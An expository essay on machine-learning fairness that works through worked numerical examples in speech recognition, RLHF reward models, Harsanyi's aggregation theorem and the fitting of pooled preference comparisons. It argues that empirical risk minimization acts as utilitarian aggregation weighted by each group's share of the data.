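# Empirical risk minimization as utilitarian aggregation weighted by share of the data

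## What do "empirical risk minimization" and "utilitarian aggregation" mean?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the basic principle behind most machine learning, means choosing the available model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Utilitarian aggregation, a principle of ethics and welfare economics, means choosing the available outcome with the highest sum of people's utilities. Both combine many individual results into one total and ignore how that total is distributed. The similarity matters when the training examples come from people, because some groups supply far more examples than others.

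### Loss, risk and groups

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A speech recognizer, for example, takes in a recording and returns a transcript that depends on its parameter values. To find good values, a developer needs a loss, which measures how far the model's output on one example is from the right answer. Recognizers usually assign probabilities to possible transcripts, and a common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. This loss is about 0.11 if the correct transcript gets probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1.

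Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper from 1991, gives the standard formal statement. Examples arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The developer would like to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over that whole distribution, but cannot compute it. ERM therefore puts the average over the n training examples in its place:

empirical risk = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n)

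Vapnik counts least squares and maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable) as cases of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Average loss can safely stand in for true risk when, as the sample grows, it approaches true risk for all candidate models at once. But true risk here is the expected loss over the distribution that produced the sample. If most recordings come from one kind of speaker, ERM favors a model that does well on that mix of speakers, even if the product's users are a different mix.

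Suppose a training set holds 90,000 recordings from speakers with a majority accent and 10,000 from speakers with a minority accent. The group risk R_g is a model's expected loss on examples from group g. A speech recognizer trained on this set has two group risks, and its overall risk is their average, with the majority's weighted nine times as heavily as the minority's. The overall risk can therefore be low even when the minority's risk is high.

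Real speech recognizers show gaps of this kind. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they compared the word error rate (mistaken words relative to words spoken) for a standard accent with the rate for the worst-served accent. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English against mainstream US English. It narrowed significantly over the period in only two datasets. Picking the worst accent makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would meet, and the systems differ in too many ways for the study to isolate the effect of training data. On *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test set of 129 hours of role-played customer calls in fourteen accents, performance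 also varied widely between accents, even for models with good averages.

An average can also hide such a gap from people evaluating a system. Metzger and colleagues count 29 hours of accented English among the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection. Errors on those 29 hours barely change the average score for the whole collection.

### Preferences as training data

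A request for advice or a poem has no single correct reply, unlike a request to transcribe a recording. Developers of language models therefore collect preference comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: the developer trains the model to follow instructions, fits a reward model to the comparisons, and then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its responses high scores.

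The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so we can infer the differences between scores from comparisons, but not a zero point.

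A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns one number, the score. Its loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the choice the person made. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all comparisons, which Lambert derives as a case of maximum likelihood. Fitting a reward model is therefore ERM, with comparisons as the examples. Someone who supplies 500 comparisons contributes 100 times as many terms to the average as someone who supplies five.

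The standard reward model also gives each response one score rather than one per person, although the people who judge responses often disagree. Even one person's judgment is hard to put on a single scale. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, lists some reasons: preferences change over time, depend on framing, and combine several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, into one judgment.

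*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, discusses direct preference optimization alongside voting rules. This method trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model. The objective is still an average over comparisons.

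### Social welfare functions

On the ethical side, the basic quantity is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one score for ranking outcomes. The weighted utilitarian sum adds up the utilities after multiplying each utility u_i by a weight w_i. Maximin uses only the lowest utility as the score. The Nash product multiplies the utilities together, so a very low utility for any one person greatly reduces the score.

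Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, place all three in one family. Take positive utilities and weights that add up to 1, and let p be any number other than zero:

welfare = (w_1 u_1^p + … + w_n u_n^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p approaches zero it becomes a weighted product, and as p falls toward minus infinity it becomes the minimum, where the weights have no effect. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies a closely related family to the benefits people receive from a predictive model. Under one of its axioms, symmetry, the score may depend on the levels of benefit but not on who has them. Unequal weights on named people or groups violate that axiom.

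The table compares three possible speech recognizers. The utilities are invented, and for the moment each group counts as if it were one person.

| Recognizer | Majority utility | Minority utility | Equal-weight sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The sum ranks B first, then A, then C. The Nash product also ranks B first but ranks C above A, because A leaves the minority with so little. Maximin ranks C first, then B, then A, although C gives the majority four units less than B and the minority only one unit more.

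These rankings assume that a unit of utility means the same thing in both columns. Measuring the minority's utility in a unit five times larger divides its numbers by five. The sums then become 10.2, 9.8 and 6, and A comes first. The ranking by Nash product does not change, because every product shrinks by the same factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the utilitarian sum requires comparing gains and losses between people, while maximin requires comparing levels, meaning who is worse off than whom. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, a 2012 utilitarian study of voting, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues say their approach assumes that people have utilities that measure strength of preference, that those utilities are comparable between people, and that the sum is the right goal. They add that none of these assumptions holds in every setting.

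### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities is the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A common modern version has three premises. First, each person ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a prospect's possible outcomes. Second, the moral ranking of prospects also follows expected utility theory. Third, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and it is morally better if it is also better for someone. It follows that the moral ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

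Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Set the moral value of two bananas, one each, at 1 and of two coconuts at 0. Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both flips, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so the third premise makes the flips equally good. The moral value of apple and strawberry together must then equal the value of the apple with a coconut for Bob plus the value of the strawberry with a coconut for Ann. If the apple has utility a on Ann's scale and the strawberry has utility s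 on Bob's, the total is

w_Ann × a + w_Bob × s

where w_Ann is the moral value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and w_Bob is the value of the reverse. The premises make both weights positive, and the choice of scale makes them add up to 1. How to split that 1 between Ann and Bob remains open. A planner who gives Ann 0.99 satisfies every premise.

Equal weights require a further principle, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Given Harsanyi's premises, impartiality puts everyone's utility on the same scale. But it has content only if it makes sense to say that Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Bob in another.

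Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem may not concern welfare at all, because its utilities describe how people rank gambles, and a sum of such numbers need not be a sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with a classical utilitarian who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. If that ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, then anyone else who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same well-being numbers. They grant that the weights need not be equal.

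The conclusion depends heavily on the "if". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that when caution about gambles with well-being is correct, the same theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that gains count for more when they go to people who are worse off. A version of Sen's objection can also be raised about a training loss, because the loss measures prediction errors, and treating its negative as someone's utility is an extra premise.

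### Data share, population share and welfare weight

Three numbers associated with a group are easy to confuse. Its data share, α_g, is the fraction of training examples that come from it. Its population share, γ_g, is the fraction of the people concerned who belong to it. Its welfare weight, w_g, is how much a unit of its utility counts in a planner's objective. Anyone with the right records can calculate the two shares, but the welfare weight is a value judgment.

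The utilities in the table of recognizers can be read as averages per group member. Speakers with the minority accent supply 10% of the recordings, so their data share is 0.1. If they make up 30% of the users, a planner who counts every user equally gives their average utility a weight of 0.3. The scores for A, B and C are then 7.3, 7.5 and 5, so this planner chooses B. A planner who uses the data share of 0.1 as the weight gets scores of 9.1, 8.5 and 5, and chooses A. The choice switches at a weight of 0.25. Both planners are weighted utilitarians, and they disagree only about how much the minority counts.

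In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) treat a classifier's accuracy as a social welfare function in which every person has the same weight and each person's utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that anyone who optimizes an unweighted average is already taking a position on how to distribute value. Their setup treats the training set as a random sample of the population, so a group's share of the data matches its share of the population, apart from chance. However, developers seldom get recordings or preference comparisons by random sampling.

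The claim to test is that ERM on pooled data selects the same model as a utilitarian planner who defines utility as negative loss and weights each group's welfare by its share of the data. A stronger claim adds that data shares match population shares, so the planner counts every person equally.

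## How does averaging loss give each group a weight equal to its share of the data?

The average loss over a training set equals the sum of the groups' average losses, each multiplied by that group's share of the data, because adding up the losses group by group gives the same total. This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any loss and any model, but interpreting it as a statement about welfare requires several further premises.

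### From one average to a weighted sum

Suppose a training set has n examples, of which n_g come from group g. The groups do not overlap, and together they cover the whole set. Write L_g for the total loss on group g's examples. Then

average loss = sum over groups of L_g / n = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × (L_g / n_g)

The factor n_g / n is the data share α_g. The factor L_g / n_g is the group's average loss in the sample, which estimates its group risk R_g. Setting aside the error in that estimate, which can be large for a small group, ERM minimizes

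sum over groups of α_g × R_g

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) splits a model's risk on a whole population in the same way, weighting each group's risk by its population share γ_g.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, make the link to collective decisions explicit. In their model, several agents disagree about the right outputs, and each judges a function by its expected loss against their own view. The goal is to minimize the average loss over agents, which they equate with maximizing social welfare. They take the same number of examples from each agent, so each has an equal share of the data. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, connects ERM with average utilitarianism in a study of search and recommendation systems, and warns that over-represented groups can dominate an average.

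A small change in the model's parameters changes each group risk at some rate, called the gradient. At a minimum where the losses are smooth, the weighted gradients cancel:

sum over groups of α_g × gradient of R_g = 0

Any small change that helps one group then hurts the others by the same amount, after weighting.

Take a model with a single parameter θ, which is also its output for everyone. The right answer is 0 for the majority, with a data share of 0.9, and 1 for the minority, with a data share of 0.1. Under squared loss the group risks are θ² and (1 − θ)², and the average loss is

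0.9 × θ² + 0.1 × (1 − θ)²

The minimum is at θ = 0.1, where the majority's loss is 0.01 and the minority's is 0.81. The gradients there are 0.2 and −1.8. Multiplying them by the data shares, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.18 and −0.18, which cancel. The minority has one ninth as many examples, but θ is nine times as far from its preferred value as from the majority's, so the gradient for each minority example is nine times as large in magnitude.

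In real training, the gradients of a neural network's loss can cancel at points other than the lowest one, and a model stuck at such a point may not be the one a planner would choose. Developers also often add a penalty on large parameter values. In the example, adding θ² to the average loss moves the minimum from 0.1 to 0.05. The penalty favors the majority, even though it doesn't refer to groups, because the majority's preferred value happens to be zero.

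### Compromise or majority rule

If we replace squared loss with absolute loss, which is the distance between the output and the right answer, the average for θ between 0 and 1 is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), or 0.1 + 0.8θ. This is smallest at θ = 0, where the majority has zero loss and the minority has a loss of 1, just as if the minority had supplied no data.

The gradients cannot cancel between 0 and 1, because absolute loss grows at the same rate at every distance. Moving toward the minority raises the majority's weighted loss by 0.9 per unit and lowers the minority's by only 0.1. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that fitting a single constant gives the mean under squared loss and the median under absolute loss. Here, a group with just 51% of the examples determines the median regardless of the other group's value.

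Other powers of the distance give other compromises. For a power p above 1, the minimum satisfies

θ / (1 − θ) = (0.1 / 0.9)^(1/(p − 1))

| Loss | Chosen θ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance^1.5 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Distance² | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Distance³ | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.42 |

The data shares are 0.9 and 0.1 in every row. How far the model moves toward a group therefore depends on both the group's weight in the sum and how fast the loss grows with distance.

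Each group prefers values of θ closer to its own, so its ranking of them stays the same whichever loss we use. Huang and colleagues make this point for all positive powers of the error, as long as the outcomes involve no chance. The power determines only how strongly people prefer a near outcome to a distant one. A utilitarian needs that information, and here it comes from the loss function. A developer who picks squared loss because it is standard for regression therefore also picks a scale for measuring harm.

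The negative-logarithm loss also leads to a compromise, but only in the model's probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question is "no" for the majority and "yes" for the minority. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it minimizes average loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.1, the minority's share of the data. A product that always displays the most probable answer will show "no" to everyone.

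Squared loss also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one agent wants the value 2 and the other wants 0, and minimizing squared loss gives 1. If the first agent claims to want 4, the result is 2. The minority in the running example could likewise get its preferred value of 1 by labeling all its examples 10. Absolute loss removes this incentive when each agent cares about one input, the set of available functions is convex, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Dekel and colleagues prove that under these conditions no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits some of its members and harms none of them. Exaggerating a label does not shift the median because a distant label has no more effect than a near one, which is also why the median ignores the minority.

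### The frontier of achievable losses

We can plot each available model as a point on a graph, with the majority's loss on the horizontal axis and the minority's on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier consists of the points for which no other model lowers one group's loss without raising the other's. In the squared-loss example, the frontier runs from (0, 1), where θ = 0, to (1, 0), where θ = 1, and curves toward the origin. At θ = 0.5 both losses are 0.25, compared with 0.5 at the midpoint of a straight line between the two ends.

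Models with the same weighted sum c lie on the line

0.9 × majority loss + 0.1 × minority loss = c

whose slope is −9. As c rises from zero, the line moves up and to the right until it first touches the frontier, at (0.01, 0.81). The slope of the frontier there is also −9, so a small increase in the majority's loss would buy a decrease nine times as large in the minority's. Changing the weights tilts the line and moves the point of contact. With equal weights it is at (0.25, 0.25).

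Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, apply this view to two groups that must share one predictive model. They call 0.9 a natural weight for a group that makes up 90% of the population, and say that a planner who wants to protect the smaller group might use 0.5 instead. They also separate the welfare weight from the sample share, because a planner can collect extra data on a group without counting its errors more heavily. In plain ERM, a group's sample share also sets its welfare weight, so a developer who wants to separate the two must set the weights explicitly.

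Under absolute loss, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Lines of equal average loss have slope −9, so the average is lowest at the end of the frontier where the majority has no loss. With equal weights, those lines would be parallel to the frontier, and every point on it would have the same average loss. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) analyzes a straight frontier like this one. Weighted sums of the objectives cannot single out any point between its ends, but sums of the objectives raised to a power above 1 can. Switching from absolute to squared loss has the same effect in the running example.

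A frontier can also bulge away from the origin. Suppose loss is the square root of distance, so it rises steeply at first and then more slowly. At θ = 0.5 both groups have a loss of 0.71, and any change in θ that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. But no choice of weights makes θ = 0.5 minimize the weighted sum of losses. If the weights add up to 1, the sum there is always 0.71, while at the best θ for the more heavily weighted group it is at most 0.5. ERM would therefore choose one of the two extremes whatever the data shares.

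The general theorems also appear in engineering, for example in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). Minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an undominated solution. The converse, that every undominated solution is selected by some weights, requires a convexity condition. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls undominated points that no weighted sum can reach "unsupported" and notes that they can occur when the choice is among separate options, as it is with finished products. Suppose a recognizer D, with majority and minority utilities of (6.5, 4.5), joins B (9, 4) and C (5, 5) from the earlier table. Neither B nor C dominates D, but for any set of weights, at least one of B and C has a higher weighted sum than D.

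Unsupported points also arise in trained models. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks that perform several prediction tasks through one shared layer. The tasks' losses correspond to group risks. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on all of them at once, so the frontier is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. In a narrower network, the tasks must share limited capacity. The achievable losses form several intersecting surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a dip where the surfaces meet, which no weighted sum reaches. Hu and colleagues prove this only for linear networks, but they find that wide enough nonlinear networks also avoid this conflict between tasks.

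They propose randomization as a remedy. In the square-root example, we could toss a fair coin between θ = 0 and θ = 1, which gives each group an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.71. Mixing models this way makes the set of achievable expected losses convex. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, let their algorithms randomize decisions for individuals, with the same effect. But a person who faces a single toss still gets one extreme or the other.

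ERM still corresponds to a utilitarian planner despite these unreachable points, because a planner who adds up the same losses with fixed weights cannot choose them either. Someone who thinks the balanced model is best among models that do not randomize must reject either the weighted sum or the measure of harm being summed.

### Working backward from a classifier to welfare weights

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, start with a trained classifier's decisions and ask which welfare weights would justify them. In their model, a planner divides a fixed budget of some good, such as loans, to maximize the weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's utility rises with the amount they receive, but each further unit adds less. Their main proposition states that for any set of classifications that minimizes a loss, some welfare weights would make the planner choose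 the same allocation.

The proof runs as follows. At an optimum, the planner cannot gain by moving a little of the good from one person to another. Each person's weight times his or her marginal utility, the gain from a little more of the good, must therefore equal the same constant k. Take the classifier's allocation as given, calculate everyone's marginal utility m_i at that allocation, and set

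w_i = k / m_i

with k chosen so that the weights add up to 1. If a little more of the good is worth four times as much to Bob as to Ann, Bob's weight is 0.2 and Ann's is 0.8. The person who would gain less has the larger weight.

The loan example in Hu and Chen's earlier paper, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), shows why such weights might be objectionable. Suppose two applicants get the same score from the classifier, but a loan would add less to the richer applicant's utility. A planner who treats them equally, as the classifier does, must give the richer applicant a larger welfare weight to make up for the smaller gain.

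The argument is weaker for yes-or-no decisions. If every approval adds the same weighted amount k to welfare, the planner is indifferent between all ways to distribute a given number of approvals, so the classifier's choice is optimal only in that it ties with every other. The 2018 version avoids this by letting the weights also rise with the classifier's score, so that the planner strictly prefers applicants with higher scores.

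The proposition may make the correspondence trivial, because its proof uses nothing about the classifier except its final allocation. We could find weights in the same way for loans handed out by a lottery or a prejudiced official. So if a decision maximizes welfare for some weights, that is very little evidence that anyone weighed people's interests in a defensible way, or at all. Hu and Chen use the implied weights more modestly, to open an allocation's priorities to criticism.

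The share-weighted sum is a stronger claim because it fixes both the utilities and the weights before training starts. We can therefore predict that doubling the minority's examples in the squared-loss case, which raises its data share from 0.1 to 0.18, will raise θ by the same amount. We can also rule out the middle point in the square-root example, because no data shares lead to it. Hu and Chen can rationalize almost anything because they give each person a separate weight and choose the weights afterward. They also take utility to come from a positive decision, whether or not it is correct, so their implied weights are not data shares.

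The decomposition holds for any division of the examples into groups, including groups defined by birthday or brand of microphone, so it gives no reason to care about accents rather than birthdays. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, sees an advantage in weighting by size, because splitting a group into parts with equal risk leaves the total unchanged. For the same reason, ERM needs no group labels, and a developer can run it without considering which groups the data contains.

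### From algebra to ethics

A share-weighted sum of losses is a utilitarian sum only if we add five premises:

1. Loss measures harm: when a model has a lower loss on a group's examples, it is better for that group.
2. Harm is comparable: a unit of loss is the same amount of harm for everyone.
3. Harms add: only the total matters, however unevenly it falls.
4. One model serves everyone.
5. The training sum covers the people whom the model affects.

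When Rosenfeld and Xu read accuracy as welfare, they need similar premises and one more: the predictions must directly determine what happens to people.

#### Loss as a measure of harm

Noisy labels can make a group's loss a bad guide to how well off the group is. Suppose the minority still wants the value 1, but its labels contain random errors that average out to zero. Under squared loss, the errors add their variance to the group's risk at every value of θ. With a variance of 0.5, the minority's measured loss at θ = 0.1 rises from 0.81 to 1.31, although the model serves the group exactly as well as before. Adding this constant doesn't change the differences in loss between models, so those differences are still a good guide, and the average loss is still lowest at θ = 0.1.

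With a variance above 1, the minority's measured loss would exceed the majority's even at θ = 1, the best value for the minority. Fallah and colleagues' linear model excludes such cases by requiring that the difference in noise between the groups not exceed the loss from using the other group's best model. Without such a condition, a planner who compares levels of loss could conclude that a group needs more help when it already has its best model.

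Under absolute loss, label noise can change the fitted model. Suppose one group supplies 60% of the examples and wants the value 1, but half its labels are 0 and half are 2. Its average absolute loss is 1 for every θ between 0 and 2, so its examples have no effect on the choice within that range. The other 40% of the examples are all labeled 0, so the overall average loss is lowest at θ = 0. If the larger group's labels had all been 1, the result would have been θ = 1, with the same share of the data.

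Noise in a model's inputs, by contrast, can cause real harm. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores predict default less well for historically underserved groups. A lender who relies on these scores makes more mistakes about those applicants, and the higher loss reflects that. Liang and colleagues mention healthcare costs, which predict the medical needs of White patients better than those of Black patients. If a developer uses costs as the label in place of needs, the model may have a low loss on costs and still predict needs poorly. Two groups can thus have the same high loss, one because its labels contain clerical errors and the other because the model serves it badly.

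Loss may also reflect the interests of someone other than the person the decision affects. When a model correctly predicts that a loan applicant will default, its loss is low and the lender benefits, but the applicant doesn't get the loan. Liang and colleagues allow their loss function to represent either the inaccuracy of a decision or the harm it does. The ethical reading requires the loss to measure harm, but developers usually train models on inaccuracy.

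Cousins raises a more technical objection to treating negative loss as utility. Many welfare functions, including the Nash product, require nonnegative utilities. Subtracting each loss from a constant C doesn't solve this in general, because squared loss has no upper limit. The choice of C can also change how models rank. For example, suppose we score two squared-loss models, θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.25, by the weighted Nash product with the data shares as exponents. With C = 1, the model at θ = 0.25 scores higher (0.87 versus 0.84), but with C = 10 it scores lower (9.89 versus 9.91).

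The weighted sum avoids this problem because a constant changes every model's total by the same amount. For other rules, Cousins proposes aggregating losses directly as "malfare", a measure of overall harm, without first converting them to utilities. This removes the arbitrary constant but does not show whether a recorded loss harms anyone.

#### Comparing harm between people

The same error can cost one person more than another. A misheard word in an emergency call matters more than one in a shopping list. Suppose a unit of squared loss does v times as much harm to a member of the minority as to a member of the majority. A planner who keeps the data shares as weights but counts real harm now minimizes

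0.9 × θ² + 0.1 × v × (1 − θ)²

The minimum is at 0.1 when v = 1, 0.25 when v = 3, and 0.5 when v = 9. Under absolute loss, the minimum stays at the majority's value until v passes 9, then jumps to the minority's value.

ERM still chooses θ = 0.1, whatever v is. If v is 3, a planner would make the same choice by giving the minority's real harm one twenty-seventh of the majority's weight, instead of one ninth. A group's data share therefore matches its welfare weight only if the stakes are equal. When they differ, people with more at stake get a smaller implied welfare weight, which is Hu and Chen's relation in another form.

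Rosenfeld and Xu propose multiplying each person's accuracy by its value to that person. They point out that people know this value better than the developer does, and that anyone who wants more accurate predictions has a reason to overstate it. The developer could estimate the value in other ways, such as from the harm caused by past errors, but would still have to decide how to compare a lost hour with a lost loan.

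#### Adding harms

To show what an average can hide, Diaz compares a system that gives three users utilities of 1, 0 and 0 with one that gives each of them 0.3. The average favors the first system, although it is useless to two of its three users. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) similarly states that the utilitarian form of malfare generally weights groups by size and does not distinguish between groups at high and low risk.

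The running example complicates this criticism. If harm is the distance from the value a group wants, average harm is 0.18 at θ = 0.1 and 0.1 at θ = 0. A utilitarian using this measure should therefore choose θ = 0, but ERM with squared loss chooses θ = 0.1. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total, so in effect it gives priority to people who are badly served.

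The result therefore has two readings. Either harm grows with the square of the distance and the planner is a utilitarian, or harm equals distance and the planner gives extra weight to large harms. Both readings give θ = 0.1. The groups' rankings of outcomes are the same for every power of the distance, so they can't be used to choose between the readings. Whether ERM is utilitarian depends on a measure of harm that must come from outside the training problem.

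Some moral views do not fit a sum of harms under either reading. Liang and colleagues allow for designers who care about the gap between two groups' errors for its own sake. Such a designer may accept higher errors for both groups to narrow the gap. Minimizing a sum of the two errors with positive weights can never justify that choice, because raising both errors always raises the sum.

#### One model and a complete sum

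The groups in the running example conflict because everyone gets the same θ. If the model could take group membership as an input, it would output 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, both losses would be zero, and the data shares would not matter. In Liang and colleagues' model, too, an algorithm that knows each person's group can minimize both groups' errors at once. But Fallah and colleagues note that US lending law is commonly read as forbidding different predictive models for different protected groups.

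The last premise fails most clearly for people who supply no data. Their share is zero, so their losses are left out of the sum, however much the model affects them. The premise can also fail partly, when a group supplies some data but its share of the data is smaller than its share of the affected population. If the group supplies at least some examples and the developer knows its population share γ_g, multiplying each example's loss by γ_g / α_g restores the population shares as weights. Rolf and colleagues discuss this form of importance weighting.

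## Does fitting pooled preference comparisons maximize people's average satisfaction?

Fitting pooled preference comparisons does not, in general, maximize people's average satisfaction. The reward model learns scores that best predict which responses people choose, and a response can win most comparisons even though it leaves people worse off on average than the alternative. The scores rank responses by average satisfaction only in some cases, such as when users want similar things or have weak preferences. In other cases, the scores can give people with strong preferences less weight than their share of the data.

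### What the pooled loss adds up

The decomposition by groups still holds for pooled comparisons, but a group's loss now measures how badly the reward model predicts the group's choices. People are affected by the responses they later get from the language model, not by how well the reward model predicts their choices.

Suppose everyone compares the same two responses, A and B, and members of group g choose A with probability p_g. If the reward model gives A a lead of d over B, it predicts the same probability of choosing A for everyone. Its average loss is lowest when that prediction equals the pooled win rate, the fraction of all comparisons that A wins:

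1 / (1 + e^−d) = sum over groups of α_g × p_g

The data shares are therefore weights on choice probabilities. A utilitarian planner would instead apply them to D_g, the utility that members of group g gain from getting A rather than B, and would choose A if the weighted sum were positive. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, the two quantities are related by an S-shaped curve:

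p_g = 1 / (1 + e^−D_g)

The curve that converts differences in utility into choice probabilities is steep near zero and almost flat for large gains and losses, so averaging the probabilities can give a different winner from averaging the utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard method maximizes average utility only if we can treat the two calculations as equivalent. The paper also gives a reason to maximize the average. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's utility, and under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine utilities that ranks responses the same way wherever those zero points lie. With maximin or the Nash product, moving the zero points can change the ranking.

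Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use two types of user to show how the standard method can pick the wrong response. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from an option, compared with a default, and 30% lose 4. The first type chooses the option 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so the pooled win rate is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The fitted reward for the option is about 0.07 higher than for the default. But the option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a utilitarian planner would keep the default. The table varies only the minority's loss.

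| Minority's loss | Average utility | Pooled win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.592 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.517 | 0.07 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.512 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 0.512 | 0.05 |

People who lose 4 already reject the option almost every time, so a larger loss hardly changes the data. If more than about 68% of users gain 1, the option wins however much the others lose. More data would not help, and neither would a better sample, because each comparison in the example already comes from a randomly chosen user.

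The example infers how much people care from how consistently they choose. Someone who rejects an option 98% of the time may care a great deal about it, or may just be well informed or attentive. If consistency reflects attention, the figure of −4 does not measure a loss of welfare, and the average of −0.5 has no ethical significance. The premise that one unit means the same for everyone therefore matters as much here as it did for prediction errors.

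### Why strong preferences get less weight

With many responses, a reward model scores each one from its features, which are numbers that describe it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, each user has his or her own weights, and the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Aouad and colleagues prove that the pooled fit then points in the direction of a reweighted average of the users' weights. Each user's part in that average is multiplied by

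average over comparisons of p × (1 − p)

where p is the user's probability of choosing one response over the other. The product p × (1 − p) is the variance of the choice. It is largest, at 0.25, for someone who is undecided, and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain.

Suppose responses differ in one feature, such as length, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. Each extra unit of length raises utility by 1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 4 for the other 30%. The average choice variance is about 0.207 for the majority and 0.091 for the minority. Weighting users by choice variance reduces the minority's share from 30% to 16%. The weighted average utility is then about 0.2 per unit, so the fitted reward increases with length, even though each extra unit lowers users' true average utility by 0.5.

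Aouad and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores users with the most extreme preferences in the limit. This is too strong for the one-feature example, because a user's weight shrinks only about as fast as the preference grows, so the product of the two levels off near 0.4. The minority's pull on the fitted reward is at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while the majority's opposing pull is 0.7 × 0.207 = 0.145. Unlike a fit with squared loss, this one caps the minority's influence, and here the cap is too low for the minority to change the direction of the fit.

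### Counting errors instead

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy called the sign estimator, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of mistakes. It chooses the reward function that gives the preferred response the higher score in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. In effect, it follows the majority on each pair as far as one reward function can.

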